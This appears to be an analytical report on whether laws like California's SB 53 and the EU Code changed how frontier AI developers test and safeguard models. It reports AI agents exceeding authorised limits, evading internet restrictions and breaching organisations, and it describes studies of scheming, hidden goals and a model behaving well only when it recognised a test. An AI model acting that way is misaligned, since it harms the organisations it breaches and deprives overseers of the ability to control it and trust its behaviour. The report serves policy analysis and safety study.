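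Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High rating calls for several protections, including what Fortune (2026) describes as safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or hides its abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the High-rated model without them. The group argued that OpenAI had also broken California law, because SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework.

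OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only to a model that combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

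OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. Fortune (2026) lists OpenAI's other protections as safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced capabilities, and enforcement. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, found the wording unambiguous. Gallagher reports that the commentators Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with him.

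OpenAI was more cautious about uncertainty over hacking than over long-range autonomy. It couldn't confirm that the model had reached the High level for hacking, so it assumed that it had. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but it relied on indirect tests and concluded that the extra safeguards weren't necessary. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, it would have added them.

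OpenAI also had time to clarify the clause before it mattered. In the system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the company predicted that its models would soon reach the High level in cybersecurity. It could have amended its framework then and published a reason, but it instead explained its interpretation in the system card released with the new model.

Nolan reports that the California Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the alleged violation was embarrassing because SB 53 sets such a low floor.

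After the Hugging Face attack in July, Fortune reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard, its protections against misalignment in models used internally. Their doubts show why the February dispute mattered in practice, since the disputed clause dealt with models acting against their developers' intentions inside the company. They don't prove that the protections would have prevented the attack.

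### Google's missing evaluation

Google faced a similar complaint in February 2026, when it updated Deep Think, a mode that gives its Gemini 3 model more time to reason. The update scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises a new evaluation after "a material increase in performance".

When the Midas Project asked for the new evaluation, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said further tests had confirmed that the update was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

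If that is right, the public used a new frontier model for seven days while Google referred to the previous model's evaluation. Google may well have tested the new model thoroughly in that time, but outsiders couldn't check because it hadn't published the results.

A rigid commitment can get in the way of better testing, as it did at Anthropic. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late because its staff were improving their methods for eliciting a model's capabilities. It also found that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. It began tracking these gaps and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

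The policy was voluntary, so admitting these lapses carried no legal penalty. Under SB 53, a developer that disclosed missing a deadline set in its legally required framework would be giving the Attorney General evidence against itself. The law could therefore make such disclosures rarer, although it also gives some protection to employees who report violations.

### What reviewers found in the tests

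The Future of Life Institute's 2026 review is the broadest recent check on the evaluations themselves. Its experts examined how nine companies tested their current flagship models. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, and the other four companies received failing grades.

The three leaders did use some strong elicitation techniques. They tested versions of their models without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests, and gave models extra software to help them complete tasks. Reviewers thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks, and one praised Anthropic's tests for deception and for the ability to do AI research.

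But none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. In such a trial, some people attempt a dangerous task, or a safe substitute for one, with the model's help, and others try without it. This gives more direct evidence of danger than a model's test scores, but it is slow. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial of this kind and found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A developer can therefore honestly conclude that the strongest method won't be ready before launch, though it may also benefit from that conclusion.

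Almost no company had its evaluations independently reviewed. Outside testers examined some models, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay theirs, and other companies disclosed little about their testers' freedom to publish. OpenAI acknowledged that its external testing finished only after staff had been using the model widely inside the company, which would have been too late if the model had been dangerous there.

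Besides relying mainly on public information, the review ended two months before EU enforcement began, so it can't show whether the laws improved testing.

### How new methods came into use

Developers adopted several stronger methods before any authority could enforce these duties. Filters that block help with weapons are the best documented. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous ones. Early in 2025, its researchers reported that a version of the system reduced the success rate of attacks in an automated test from 86 to 4.4 per cent. This version needed about 24 per cent more computing power and refused slightly more harmless requests.

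Anthropic began using classifiers of this kind in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. It later said it had developed them because of its own policy. The policy required strong protection against misuse for chemical and biological weapons but let the company's engineers choose the technique, much as an open-ended duty would. This is good evidence that such a duty can produce a stronger method, even an expensive one. But Anthropic wrote the duty itself, and it dropped the commitments for higher levels when it expected them to cost too much.

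Tests for deception came from outside the companies. In December 2024, OpenAI published results from Apollo Research, a British group that had tested whether its o1 model would scheme against its developers. Apollo later tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release that version. Anthropic published the advice in the final model's system card and described its later fixes, though no law then in force required it to disclose the episode.

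Interpretability took longer to move from research into release decisions. In March 2025, Anthropic described an experiment in which it trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, and it was the only team that could talk to the model but couldn't examine its internal workings or training data. In September, Anthropic used interpretability to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release because it was worried that the model behaved well only when it recognised a test. When researchers suppressed this recognition inside the model, it misbehaved more often in some tests, and Anthropic published the result even though this stronger method made the model look less safe.

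OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in the summer of 2025 and published the results in August. Anthropic found that some OpenAI models were too willing to help with misuse, while OpenAI found that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure. The companies wanted to find problems that each had missed when testing its own models. The models were already on sale, however, so no release depended on the results.

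| Method | Date | Law at the time | Company's stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests for deception | December 2024 | No frontier duty yet applied | To check whether models scheme |
| Weapons classifiers | May 2025 | No frontier duty yet applied | To meet Anthropic's own policy |
| Cross-tests | Summer 2025 | EU duties began on 2 August, without enforcement | To find gaps in each company's tests |
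| Interpretability before release | September 2025 | EU duties applied, without enforcement | To see whether a model recognised tests |
| Sabotage risk report on a new flagship | February 2026 | SB 53 in force; EU duties not yet enforceable | To avoid relying on a subjective threshold |

SB 53 is a plausible cause only for the sabotage report. Anthropic promised these reports when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, after California had passed the law but before it took effect. Two weeks after the sabotage report, Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports, which Williams and Freund note contain broadly the information that SB 53 and the EU's Code expect companies to report. The law may have made the work easier to justify, but Anthropic said it did the work because it could no longer confidently rule out a dangerous level of ability.

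### After the break-in at Hugging Face

Developers reacted to the 2026 incidents much faster than they had to the laws. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack. By 7 August, according to Reuters, it had paused any internal work on its unreleased Astra model that didn't meet strengthened controls. Axios reported later that month that OpenAI had also stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the company paused more work and shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

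Anthropic found that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Halting the evaluations made another breach less likely, but also meant the company measured less of what its models could do. A serious incident can thus lead a developer to test less, at least until it can test safely.

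The companies lost time and perhaps revenue to these pauses, whereas most of the changes linked to SB 53 were to documents. But a pause isn't itself a better safety method, and a company can lift it once attention moves elsewhere. Whether the strengthened controls stay in place will be a better test of lasting change.

The law may still have influenced the response, since a company that expected questions about security from the AI Office in August had an extra reason to act quickly. But OpenAI and Anthropic had urgent problems to fix even without regulatory scrutiny.

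### Rival explanations for the changes

Most of the new methods came before enforcement, so enforcement was probably not their main cause. Developers might have acted in anticipation of the laws. Anthropic has said it hoped that its 2023 policy would become an industry standard or inform legislation, and a company gains from a law that requires what it already does. That would give it a reason to adopt methods early and publicise them, but less reason to publish results that made its own models look dangerous.

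Customer demand probably doesn't explain the weapons classifiers. A business that uses Claude to write software gains almost nothing from a filter against biological weapons and may face more refusals. Customers have more reason to demand the controls that followed the 2026 incidents, since an agent that exceeds its authorised limits could damage their own systems.

Concern for reputation could explain some of what developers have done. A company that publishes an unflattering test can gain a reputation for honesty, and testing each other's models made both OpenAI and Anthropic look cooperative. But this concern didn't stop Anthropic from dropping the pause commitment, even though Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in the company because of the decision.

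Staff conviction explains more of what happened at Anthropic. The company designed its policy partly as an "internal forcing function", so that employees who worried about catastrophe could insist on safeguards as the organisation grew. This fits the effort it put into classifiers and interpretability before any law required them. But conviction also gave it a reason to give up the pause. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful rivals continued, it would lose the ability to do safety research.

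Meta and xAI offer a rough check on the Code's influence. Meta refused to sign it and rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's index between the winter of 2025 and the summer of 2026, while xAI signed the safety chapter and fell from fourth to seventh. Two companies are too few to show how much the Code matters, and the index measures much more than testing, but signing was neither necessary nor sufficient for a developer to improve its standing.
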